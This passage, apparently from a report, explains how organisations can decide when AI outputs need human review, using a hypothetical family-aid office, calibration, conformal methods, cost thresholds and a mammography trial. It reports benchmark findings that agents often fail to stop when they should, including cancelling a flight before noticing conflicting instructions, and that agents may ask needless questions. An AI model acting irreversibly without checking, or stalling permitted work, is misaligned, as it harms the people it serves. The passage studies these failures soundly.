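A probability of 0.99 is useful only if the model is right on about 99 of every 100 files that receive it. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy in this way at every level. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the softmax formula forces the numbers into the range from 0 to 1 but does not make them match reality, and that too little data or biased data can make them unreliable.

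To check calibration, the office has to establish the right outcome for a batch of files and compare. With invented figures for 1,000 files, the result might look like this:

| Average stated probability | Files | Right | Share right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 12 |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 12 |
| 99% | 900 | 874 | 97.1% | 26 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% | 50 |

The system is underconfident in the first row, calibrated in the second and overconfident in the third. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) computes by weighting the gap between stated and actual accuracy in each row by that row's share of the files. Here it is 0.04 × 10 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.90 × 1.9 = 2.1 percentage points. This average is low even though the third row has nearly three times the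 nine errors that a calibrated system would make there.

If the office reviewed every file below 90 percent, it would open 100 files and could catch 24 of the 50 errors. The other 26 would go through. Opening 100 files at random would turn up about five errors.

The provider can recalibrate the system by learning a correction from files held back from training. If the correction turns 99 percent into 97, the probabilities become more accurate, but the files stay in the same order, with the same 26 errors at the top. A system that gives every application a probability of 95 percent could even be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for selecting files.

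### Several models and sets of outcomes

A provider can also train an ensemble, which is several versions of a model, each trained from a different random starting point or on a different part of the data. Suppose five versions estimate the probability of refusal for one file at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.15. The average is 0.58 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.33. If all five versions give 0.58 for another file, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero.

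The average alone would treat both files as equally doubtful, but the reasons differ. For the second file, all versions rate the evidence as nearly balanced, and another document from the family might settle the matter. For the first, the result depends on chance differences in training, which suggests that the training data contained few similar files. The caseworker has to decide that file without much help from the system. The signal fails where all versions learned the same mistake. If the office wrongly refused families from one district for years and the provider trained the system on those decisions, all five versions will probably refuse them too.

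Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible outcomes with a guarantee attached. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the method, which would work as follows in the aid office if it accepted an error rate α of 3 percent:

1. Set aside n = 500 files that played no part in training and establish the right outcome for each.
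2. Give each file a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the right outcome. A high score means that the system was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 486th. Suppose it is 0.82.
4. For a new file, list every outcome with a probability of at least 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

File A gets a list of two outcomes, full aid and refusal, and file B gets all three. A file with 0.97 for full aid gets only that outcome. The office could then review every file whose list has more than one outcome.

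The list is guaranteed to contain the right outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α. If no scores are tied, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so here it lies between 97 and 97.2 percent. Both bounds hold even for a bad model, though its lists are long or uninformative.

The guarantee requires the 500 files and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. The new file's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so it has a 486/501, or 97 percent, chance of being among the lowest 486. This reasoning fails if the 500 files came only from applicants who complained, or if the rules on aid have changed since.

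Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over all files. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, the lists could contain the right outcome for 98 percent of the others but only 88 percent of the self-employed, and still average 97 percent. Hullman and colleagues point out that people sometimes misread the guarantee as applying to the individual case. Variants of the method give a separate guarantee for each group that the office names in advance, but they need more data.

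A list with one entry can also be wrong. At 97 percent, up to 300 of the office's 10,000 monthly lists may omit the right outcome, and any of these with a single entry go through unread. Raising the target to 99 percent would help little. In the calibration table, predictions for 26 of 1,000 files were wrong at an average stated probability of 99 percent, so the cut-off would have to fall to roughly 1 percent to include the right outcomes for those files. Many lists would then contain outcomes that hardly anybody thinks possible, and the caseworker would again have to read a large share of the files.

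### Files unlike the training data

The softmax numbers add up to 1 for any input, so the system may still produce 0.98 for refusal if an applicant uploads a restaurant menu instead of a payslip. Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how far the input is from the training data.

The simplest version computes how many standard deviations each piece of information is from the training average. If households in the training data had three members on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, a household of eleven is (11 − 3) / 1.5 = 5.3 standard deviations away. Other versions measure how far a file is from the most similar training files, which also catches unusual combinations, such as a 19-year-old with four children and a pension.

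An unusual file may still be scored correctly. A rule that flags such files will send the caseworker many from large families whose entitlement is obvious, and some of these families will wait longer for their money. It will also miss files whose values are ordinary but false. A payslip that shows 4,500 euros instead of 450 because of a typing error looks like thousands of others.

### What language models report about themselves

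Many newer systems contain a large language model, which processes and generates text. Suppose the aid office used one to extract incomes from payslips and letters. The most obvious signal would be a confidence rating generated by the model with each answer.

Michael and colleagues tested this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age. When the guess had to fall within one year, they stated 34 percent confidence on average, but the true probability was under 10 percent. Stated confidence is therefore most misleading on difficult cases, where the office most needs it. Across all the age-at-death questions, the expected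 calibration error was about 4 points for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 15 for the others.

Results from newer models are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25 percent gives 0.1875. Two models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, but five did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was also one of the newest.

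ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration differ, because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That particular comparison is weak, since the two models concerned have the same score to three decimals. A Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often, so it does not measure calibration alone. The results for the bottom five support the claim better.

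A small model's stated confidence can be almost useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. Entropy computed from their output probabilities separates right from wrong answers considerably better. The aid office might well choose a model of this size, because it can run on the office's own computers and keep families' documents in the building. In that case, the office should use the output probabilities instead of the stated confidence.

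### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach is to run the model repeatedly on the same question and check whether the answers agree. Comparing the wording is not enough, because "1,450 euros net" and "net pay of €1,450" mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and computes the entropy over the groups. The formula is the same as before, except that p is now the number of answers in a group divided by the number of samples (*HalluScan*, 2026).

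Suppose the model reads a blurred payslip ten times and answers 1,450 euros seven times, 1,540 twice and 4,150 once. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80. If all ten answers agreed, it would be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the exact words. The models were from 2023, and ten runs took roughly ten times as much computation as one. The method also sometimes groups answers wrongly. In one example, it flagged a right answer because some runs gave a full date and others only the year. In the aid office, a similar mistake could occur if some answers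 gave monthly income and others annual income.

### When an agent stops to ask

AI agents can prompt a review by stopping to ask the user a question. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined half a million sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 percent to clarify a vague request and 11 percent to get approval before an action.

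These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and Claude itself did the classifying. Anthropic adds that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. How often it stops doesn't show whether it stops at the right moments, since an agent that asked about a random tenth of payslips would also stop often.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records, means it should refuse or ask. An agent earns credit only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5 percent. On average, the models handled 81 percent of the tasks they should do but stopped properly in only 59 percent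 of those they should not.

The scores varied by type of problem. They were highest, at 67 percent, where the agent lacked a necessary tool, and lowest, at 28 percent, where pieces of evidence conflicted. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74 percent of the failures happened after the warning had appeared in the agent's data, but it had no effect on what the agent did. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding out that the requested replacement conflicted with other instructions. Liu and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

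Simply telling a model to ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models with such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Training works better, at least in tests. Li and colleagues trained a small model that beat a larger one on three question sets, and Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that a trained model got better at both asking for help and completing its coding tasks.

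An office should treat an agent's question as a reason to review the case, but it can't assume that no review is needed when the agent doesn't ask one. If the agent finds two different incomes in a file, ordinary software can compare the numbers and hold the letter even if the agent doesn't mention the difference.

### Facts about the case

These signals do not depend on the model's confidence in its own answer, and the simplest example is high stakes. The office can add up how much money an application involves over a year and ask on the form whether the family has received an eviction notice. High stakes can outweigh a low probability of error. If a refusal has a 2 percent chance of being wrong and an error would cost the family 6,000 euros, the expected loss is 120 euros. A grant of 300 euros with a 30 percent chance of being wrong has an expected loss of only 90 euros.

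Irreversibility needs a clear definition before it can be used to trigger a review. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing every such action would therefore take little time in most software work. In the aid office, however, every decision ends in a letter, so the same definition would cover all 10,000 files. The office would do better to ask what would happen to the family before a correction could reach them, which the eviction question on the form partly covers.

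A human review process shouldn't rely on an AI agent being more careful when an action has lasting effects. Liu and colleagues found that agents stopped properly in 59 percent of cases where the task would have changed something and 62 percent where it only produced information. The difference is small, and if anything the agents did worse when the task would have changed something.

Missing data is easy to measure by counting the empty fields, but the count has to run on the form as submitted. Many systems fill gaps with an average or typical value before they compute the score. If a family leaves out its rent and the software inserts 700 euros, the caseworker sees a complete file. The count still won't catch information that the form never asks for.

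A system's output can conflict with a rule, or two sources can conflict with each other. If the law grants aid to every family below a certain income and the system refuses one, either the refusal or the recorded income must be wrong. The office can detect this with one line of code, even in files where the system reports a 99 percent probability. For two sources, it can compute the relative difference. With a declared income of 1,200 euros and a tax record of 1,500, this is 300 / 1,500 = 20 percent. The comparison misses mistakes that both sources share, for instance when an employer reports a wrong salary to the tax office and prints it on the payslip.

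### Patterns that no single file shows

Drift means that the cases or the right answers change over time, making a system that once worked well less accurate. The office can detect changes in the cases without opening any files. If 20 percent of its 10,000 monthly decisions are normally refusals, the monthly share should vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000) = 0.4 percentage points. A month with 22 percent refusals is five standard deviations above normal, so the office should find out why. The cause may be harmless, such as a campaign that encouraged more people to apply.

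Changes in which decisions are correct are harder to detect. If rents rise by 15 percent and the system keeps using the old cost of living, it may still refuse 20 percent of applications while more of those refusals are wrong. The office can find this out only by checking files against current rents.

Error gaps between groups also show up only across many cases. Each wrong refusal of a self-employed applicant looks like an ordinary mistake, and a caseworker who handles five such cases a month may see nothing unusual. To measure the gap, the office must calculate each group's error rate separately. It must also choose which error to count, because a group can have few wrong grants but many wrong refusals.

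Differences in error rates between groups take longer to detect when a group is small. Suppose 20 of 200 checked files are from self-employed applicants and three of the 20 contain errors. Their error rate is 15 percent, three times the overall rate of 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 36 percent. The office would need to pool several months of results or check extra files from self-employed applicants. It also cannot compute a gap for a characteristic it does not record, such as ethnicity.

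In the template from Gaube and colleagues, both problems belong to the systemic layer. After a drift alarm, the office knows that it should investigate, but not which of the month's letters to hold.

### Complaints and doubts

A complaint comes from the person who knows most about the case, and it may contain facts that the file lacks. The office should record the number of complaints, what each one concerns, and the share it upholds. Four complaints in a month about unrecognised childcare costs may point to a fault, even among 10,000 cases. If the office reverses half of the contested refusals, it should check the uncontested ones too. An office that relies on complaints alone will still miss most wrong grants.

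The caseworker's own doubt is a signal that no formula produces. She may know that a local factory closed last week, so the payslips in front of her describe jobs that no longer exist. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason people interrupted the agent, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Her doubt is a good reason to ask a colleague for a second opinion or to look for similar files. But she can only doubt files she has opened, so she cannot use it to decide which of the 10,000 to open first.

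### Confident errors and random sampling

In the calibration table, 26 of the 50 errors had a stated probability of around 99 percent. An uncertainty cut-off that caught them would also send the other 874 files in that row to review, so the office would have to read nearly everything. These errors tend to have systematic causes, such as wrong decisions in the training data, an outdated rule or a mistyped income. The model's stated probability is high because the file looks clear.

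Agreement between repeated answers fails in the same way. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, had language models answer each question 15 more times and picked out the errors that the models repeated every time. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, which is roughly chance or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Farquhar and colleagues had already warned that their method does not help with consistent mistakes.

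This result is partly true by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the errors for their lack of variation and then tested a method that looks for variation. Two of their other findings are more informative. Detectors that read the model's internal state instead of relying on repetition also got worse on these errors. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, uncertainty signals may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

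A second model can help catch errors that one model makes consistently. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B, another developer's model, consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues' detector found more of these consistent errors when they added evidence from a second model. The questions covered trivia and science, though, and two systems trained on the aid office's past decisions would probably share more mistakes.

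Random sampling is the check that does not depend on any model. The office draws files at random, so that every file has a known chance of selection, including those where the system is 99 percent confident, and a caseworker establishes the right outcome for each file drawn. Suppose uncertainty triggers send 1,000 of the month's 10,000 files to review, and 260 of the remaining 9,000 are wrong. The office draws 200 of the 9,000 and finds six errors, or 3 percent. That suggests about 270 errors among the 9,000, although the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 125 to 575. The system's stated probabilities implied only 90. The office now has good evidence that the system is overconfident, which it could not have obtained from those probabilities alone.

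The sample still has the weaknesses that the EDPS paper lists. Reviewing it corrects six files but leaves around 254 wrong, and it can miss rare faults. If a software bug affects 50 of the 9,000 files, a month's sample has about a one in three chance of containing none of them. Sampling every month quickly reduces the chance of missing the bug altogether, but only if the bug persists and the caseworker recognises it.

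Where software decides which files people may skip, someone needs to check a sample of the skipped files. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives the example of a hiring tool that picks out applicants whom the AI has obviously assessed fairly, so that the overseer has far fewer cases to examine. The tool can be wrong about which assessments are obviously fair, and an employer who never samples the skipped applications will not find out.

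The easiest signals for the aid office to use are the monthly sample and those that ordinary software can check, such as conflicts and missing data. Confidence scores are worth adding once the office has checked their calibration. The office has to decide separately how low a probability or how large a conflict should trigger a review. Each signal adds to the alerts that caseworkers have to take seriously.

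| Signal | In the aid office | Catches | Misses | Before the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability, entropy | Spread between full aid, reduced aid and refusal | Borderline files | Confident errors | Yes |
| Ensemble disagreement | Five versions of the model score each file | Types of file with little training data | Mistakes common to all versions | Yes |
| Conformal prediction set | More than one possible outcome on the list | Ambiguous files | Wrong lists with one entry; weak coverage in small groups | Yes |
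| Input unlike the training data | A household of eleven | Unfamiliar files, wrong documents | False but ordinary values | Yes |
| Language model's stated confidence | Confidence in an income it reads from a payslip | Some doubtful readings | Many errors on hard documents | Yes |
| Repeated answers | Ten readings of a blurred payslip | Arbitrary errors | Errors that recur every time | Yes |
| Agent's question | The agent stops over a missing form | Some gaps and unclear requests | Many conflicts between sources | Yes, if it stops in time |
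| High stakes, irreversible effect | An eviction notice; a large yearly sum | Errors that would do most harm | Harm the form does not ask about | Yes |
| Missing data | Empty fields on the original form | Scores that rest on filled-in values | Facts the form does not ask for | Yes |
| Conflict with a rule or source | Refusal below the legal income limit; income 20 percent off the tax record | Contradictions, even at 99 percent | The same mistake in both sources | Yes |
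| Drift | Monthly share of refusals; accuracy in checked files | A change affecting many files | One-off errors | Mostly after |
| Error gap between groups | Wrong refusals by type of employment | Systematic disadvantage | Groups that are small or that the office does not record | After |
| Complaint or appeal | A family contests its refusal | Wrong refusals, facts outside the file | Wrong grants, families who stay silent | After |
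| Caseworker's doubt | She knows the factory has closed | Facts outside the data | Files she never opens | Only if she opens the file |
| Random sample | 200 files drawn by lottery | Confident errors, as a rate | Most individual errors; rare faults | Either |

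## Setting the threshold at which a signal becomes a trigger

Organisations often choose thresholds because they are round numbers, such as a stated probability of 90 percent or an income gap of 10 percent. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does, how much time and money a review takes, and how often the reviewer gets the case right. An organisation that has those figures can work out the threshold with a short calculation.

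### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the system's output for a file is wrong, which the office can estimate from signals whose calibration it has checked. Let L be the loss from an error and k the cost of a review, both in euros. When a caseworker reviews outputs, she corrects a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly changes a share f of the right ones.

If nobody reviews the file, the expected loss is pL. If the caseworker reviews it, the office pays k in any case. She misses an existing error with probability p(1 − c) and creates a new one with probability (1 − p)f. Review pays when the total is lower than the loss without it:

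k + p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)fL < pL

Collecting the terms with p on the right gives k + fL < p(c + f)L, and dividing by (c + f)L gives the threshold:

p > (f + k/L) / (c + f)

If the reviewer is perfect, c is 1, f is 0, and the condition simplifies to p > k/L. This is the reject rule from C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek describe in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). If a review costs 20 euros and an error costs 1,000, a perfect reviewer should see every file on which the system has more than a 2 percent chance of being wrong.

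For a fallible reviewer, suppose that c is 0.6, f is 0.02 and k is 20 euros, of which about 7 euros pay for ten minutes of the caseworker's time and the rest covers supervision and delay. These figures and all those in the table, including the number of files above each threshold, are invented.

| Loss from an error (L) | Share of errors corrected (c) | Threshold for p | Files above it, of 10,000 | Review rate | Hours a month |
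|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 0.6 | 6.5% | 1,500 | 15% | 250 |
| €5,000 | 0.6 | 3.9% | 3,000 | 30% | 500 |
| €1,000 | 0.3 | 12.5% | 600 | 6% | 100 |

In the first row, the threshold is (0.02 + 0.02) / 0.62 = 6.5 percent. A file with a 10 percent chance of error has an expected loss of 100 euros without review and 20 + 40 + 18 = 78 euros with it. A file with a 5 percent chance has an expected loss of 50 euros without review and 59 euros with it, so the office should not review it.

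Article 14(3) requires oversight "commensurate with the risks". These risks correspond roughly to p and L, but the Act sets no value for either and does not mention k, c or f. The aid office could use the same formula to defend a review rate of 6, 15 or 30 percent as commensurate.

In the third row, an office whose caseworkers catch only 30 percent of errors has a higher threshold and reviews fewer files, so it saves money by having poor reviewers. The formula treats the catch rate, c, as fixed, although the office can raise it through training or better screens.

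*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads documents such as invoices and bank statements. It uses a single rate for errors that remain after review, whether the reviewer missed them or introduced them. This is simpler, but the rate depends on which files reach the reviewer. With the invented values, the caseworker leaves 3.9 percent of files wrong if 5 percent were wrong to begin with, and 21 percent if half were.

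The review cost can also differ from file to file, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows in its statement of Chow's rule. If checking a self-employed applicant's papers takes three times as long, k rises to 60 euros and the threshold in the first row rises from 6.5 to 12.9 percent. Families with complicated circumstances would then have to reach a higher threshold than others to get a review, which few people would call fair.

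### Refusals and grants need different thresholds

As L grows without limit, k/L approaches zero and the threshold approaches f / (c + f), which is 3.2 percent here. Below that threshold, the caseworker introduces more errors than she corrects, however serious the errors are. This would be a strong argument against AESIA's recommendation to validate every output, which amounts to a threshold of zero.

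But the formula uses the same loss for spoiling a correct decision as for missing an error, and in the aid office these losses differ. If the caseworker wrongly overturns a refusal, the office pays money it does not owe. If M is the loss from a spoiled decision, the condition becomes p > (k + fM) / (cL + fM). Suppose a wrong refusal costs a family 5,000 euros and a wrong grant costs the office 300. The threshold for a refusal is then (20 + 6) / (3,000 + 6) = 0.9 percent. For a grant, L and M swap values, and the threshold is (20 + 100) / (180 + 100) = 43 percent.

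In the calibration table in the section on signals, the system got 2.9 percent of files wrong even where it stated 99 percent confidence. If refusals are no more accurate than that, the office should read all of them and very few grants. The formula then gives the same result as the simple rule on refusals, which doesn't require estimating p for each file.

### How exact the probabilities have to be

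*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) weakens this objection by pointing out that one only has to know which side of the threshold a case is on. If an error is five times as bad as a review, the software may decide any case it is more than 80 percent likely to get right, whether the exact probability is 88 or 96 percent.

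The office can therefore concentrate its calibration checks around the threshold. Files with a stated error chance of 1 percent and a true one of 2.9 percent fall below a threshold of 3.9 percent on either figure, so they go out unread regardless. With a threshold of 2 percent, the same overconfidence would let 900 of every 1,000 files go out unread when a caseworker should have seen them.

### Starting from the staff or from an error limit

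Many offices never estimate L, the loss from an error. They set a number of review hours and use them on the files most likely to be wrong. With 100 hours a month, the caseworker can read 600 files, and in the invented distribution the last of these has a 12.5 percent chance of being wrong. If she corrects 60 percent of errors, stopping there is right only if k/L = 0.125 × 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.0575, which makes L about 350 euros. By approving the 100 hours, the manager has valued a wrong decision at that amount, probably without knowing it.

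One can set a cost for each review, a maximum error rate among the cases the software decides, or a minimum share of cases it must decide. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which sends a case to a person when its expected loss exceeds a cut-off. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) trains a model under a cap on reviews by searching for the review cost that corresponds to the cap.

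A fixed budget is easy to run because it needs only a ranking of the files, not calibrated probabilities. But it does not adjust to what happens during the month. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of sending a case to an expert as dependent on the queue, since a file that joins 200 others delays all that come after it. If a provider's update doubles the number of wrong scores, the office still reviews 600 files and sends out the additional errors in its letters.

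Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors published in 2024, starts from an error limit instead. *IntroConformal* (2026) distinguishes it from ordinary conformal prediction, which controls how often a set of outcomes contains the right one. Risk control limits a loss that the user defines, such as the share of files that are both wrong and unread.

*CORA* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that operate mobile apps. A model gives every planned action a risk score, and the agent acts alone if the score does not exceed a threshold τ. The user chooses a limit α. With n checked examples, the method takes the largest τ for which

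(harmful examples with a score of at most τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The aid office could set the threshold by sorting the 1,000 files in its calibration table by stated probability. At α = 1 percent, it can let at most nine wrong files through, because (9 + 1) / 1,001 is just under 0.01. The 900 files with a stated probability of about 99 percent contain 26 errors, so if these are spread evenly, only about a third of the files can go out unread. At α = 3 percent, the office can let 29 errors through and has to read only about 8 percent of the files. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 percent cuts the monthly reviews from roughly 6,700 to 800, a drop that few people choosing between the two limits would expect.

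The limit is a percentage of all files, including those a caseworker reads. At α = 1 percent, if only a third of files go out unread, up to 3 percent of that third may be wrong. *CORA* states that at most 1 percent of autonomous actions will be harmful on average, but its formula limits harmful autonomous actions as a share of all planned actions.

The office needs only files with a verified correct outcome, at least 99 for a limit of 1 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent, and new files must resemble them. It does not need to know c, f, k or L. But the guarantee holds on average over many possible samples, so an office that drew an unusually easy sample may exceed the limit. *IntroConformal* therefore uses a stricter variant that keeps the risk below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It also warns against trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the most convenient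 one. In its example, separate tests at a limit of 10 percent support a joint guarantee only at up to 17 percent.

The method also counts a file as safe once it reaches a caseworker, even if she approves the error. For an office with c = 0.3, the true share of wrong letters would be considerably higher than α.

### Sending files to whoever does better

A threshold on p depends only on how likely the system is to be wrong. Suppose the system has a 70 percent chance of being right on each of two files. The caseworker would be right 95 percent of the time on the first, because she knows the local employer, and 60 percent of the time on the second, because the income documents come from abroad. The system's 30 percent chance of error is far above any threshold in the table, so both files would trigger a review, but a review helps only with the first.

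Learning to defer trains a model to make this distinction. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes two parts, a classifier that predicts the outcome and a rejector that passes the case to a human expert when the expert is more likely to be right. The rejector estimates the formula's c and f for each type of file, while the simple threshold uses one average for all types.

Training a system to decide when to defer to a person takes much more data than setting a threshold. For every training file, the office must know the right outcome and what the caseworker would have decided, preferably without seeing the system's output. At ten minutes each, 5,000 files take about 833 hours. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that training can work with substantially fewer expert answers. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calculates how many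 expert evaluations an organisation needs before it can safely release AI answers without review.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) tested several training methods on small photographs labelled by about 2,700 online workers. With 20 annotators to choose from, one common method sent at least 99 percent of the pictures to people, and its accuracy of about 95 percent came entirely from them. An office that looked only at accuracy would have judged the method a success. The paper's own method worked better with large groups of annotators.

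Standard methods also assume that the expert's skill stays the same, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* points out. Caseworkers get better with practice, tire, leave, and have to learn new rules whenever parliament changes the law on aid. After each such change, the office would have to collect their decisions again.

A more basic objection for high-risk systems is that the model can be more accurate than the caseworker and still be wrong too often. In the file with the foreign documents, the model would decide because the caseworker does worse, and a family would receive a letter with a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The sensible response is to ask for a translation, but neither the classifier nor the rejector can produce that output.

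### An AI score that decides how many radiologists look

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a threshold of this general kind in Sweden's national breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either the usual double reading or a procedure with AI support.

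*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a commercial system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software flagged the 1 percent of scans with the highest risk as "extra high", and the radiologists had instructions to call these women back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The radiologists could see the score and, at the end of their reading, marks on suspicious areas. If the software failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

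| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Workload fell by 44 percent and the number of cancers found rose by 29 percent. The last two rows come from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that a doctor diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They matter most here because a procedure with fewer readers might miss more tumours. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88, with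 a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Any increase in interval cancers with AI support is therefore probably below 20 percent, the margin the researchers set beforehand, but the trial does not show a reduction.

That margin served the same purpose as L in the formula. At 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, 20 percent more would mean about 35 additional cases per 100,000. The researchers had to decide that they could call the new procedure no worse even if it might cause up to that many, and they could not have derived that decision from a statistical method.

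The manufacturer calibrated the scores to place about a tenth of scans in each group, and two radiologists read each scan in the top group. This threshold did not come from a cost calculation. In the trial, only 7.2 percent of scans scored 10. The shortfall of roughly 1,500 scans was harmless here, but it shows that a cut-off set on one population can produce a different review rate in another from the first day. Hernström and colleagues tested only one cut-off, so nobody knows whether double reading from a score of 9 would have found more cancers.

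MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can direct expert attention well, at least among experienced staff, since 14 of the 16 radiologists had read screening scans for more than five years. It provides little evidence about cases that no human reads, because a radiologist looked at every scan. Its results also don't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the marks on the images. The radiologists called back only 39 percent of the women the system rated as extra high risk, so they were evidently not just following the score.

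The closest equivalent for the aid office would be for one caseworker to read all 2,000 refusals and a second to read the riskiest 200 again. The second reading would take about 33 hours a month.

### Who should choose L and c

The provider knows most about p, since it has the test data, and Article 9 already requires it to define probabilistic thresholds for testing. But it cannot measure c, which depends on the caseworkers at each office. It also has a commercial reason to assume a low L, because a system that sends 6 percent of files to review is easier to sell than one that sends 30 percent.

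The deployer can measure k from its payroll, and c and f from planted errors or second readings. It should not set L alone. The aid office pays for every review, while the family bears most of the loss from a wrong refusal, so whoever manages the budget will tend to see that loss as small. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends that an organisation's business, control and risk owners define the loss. This is fine for a bank that misreads its own invoices, but in the aid office all of these people would work for the office, and none would represent the family.

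A regulator or legislator has a better claim than a local office to judge how bad a wrong refusal is, but it does not know how good that office's caseworkers are. Canada's government, for example, grades severity in advance with four impact levels. For family aid, an authority could set a minimum L, or a maximum share of wrong refusals, and leave k and f to the offices. It could also require them to assume a c of at least 0.6. An office whose caseworkers catch only 30 percent of errors would then have to do as many reviews as one whose caseworkers catch 60 percent, and would have a reason to train them.

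The ministry that sets L may also fund the office, which would give it a similar interest in a low figure. Publishing the figure would help, because advocates for families could then dispute it. A deployer may state its values of L and c in the impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act, but the Act does not require it to.

### Whether money can stand for a right

Franc and colleagues note that a review cost is hard to define when it has different units from the loss. Unlike staff time, a family's right to equal treatment is not easy to express in euros.

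Those in favour of setting a price can argue that every threshold short of reviewing everything implies one, as the 100-hour budget did, and that a written price is easier to criticise than a hidden one. Health economists use an explicit price. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health, and compare the cost per unit with a limit on what the health system will pay. ISPOR's *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* reports a modelling study in which screening with AI cost 303,279 dollars per quality-adjusted life year, above the usual limit.

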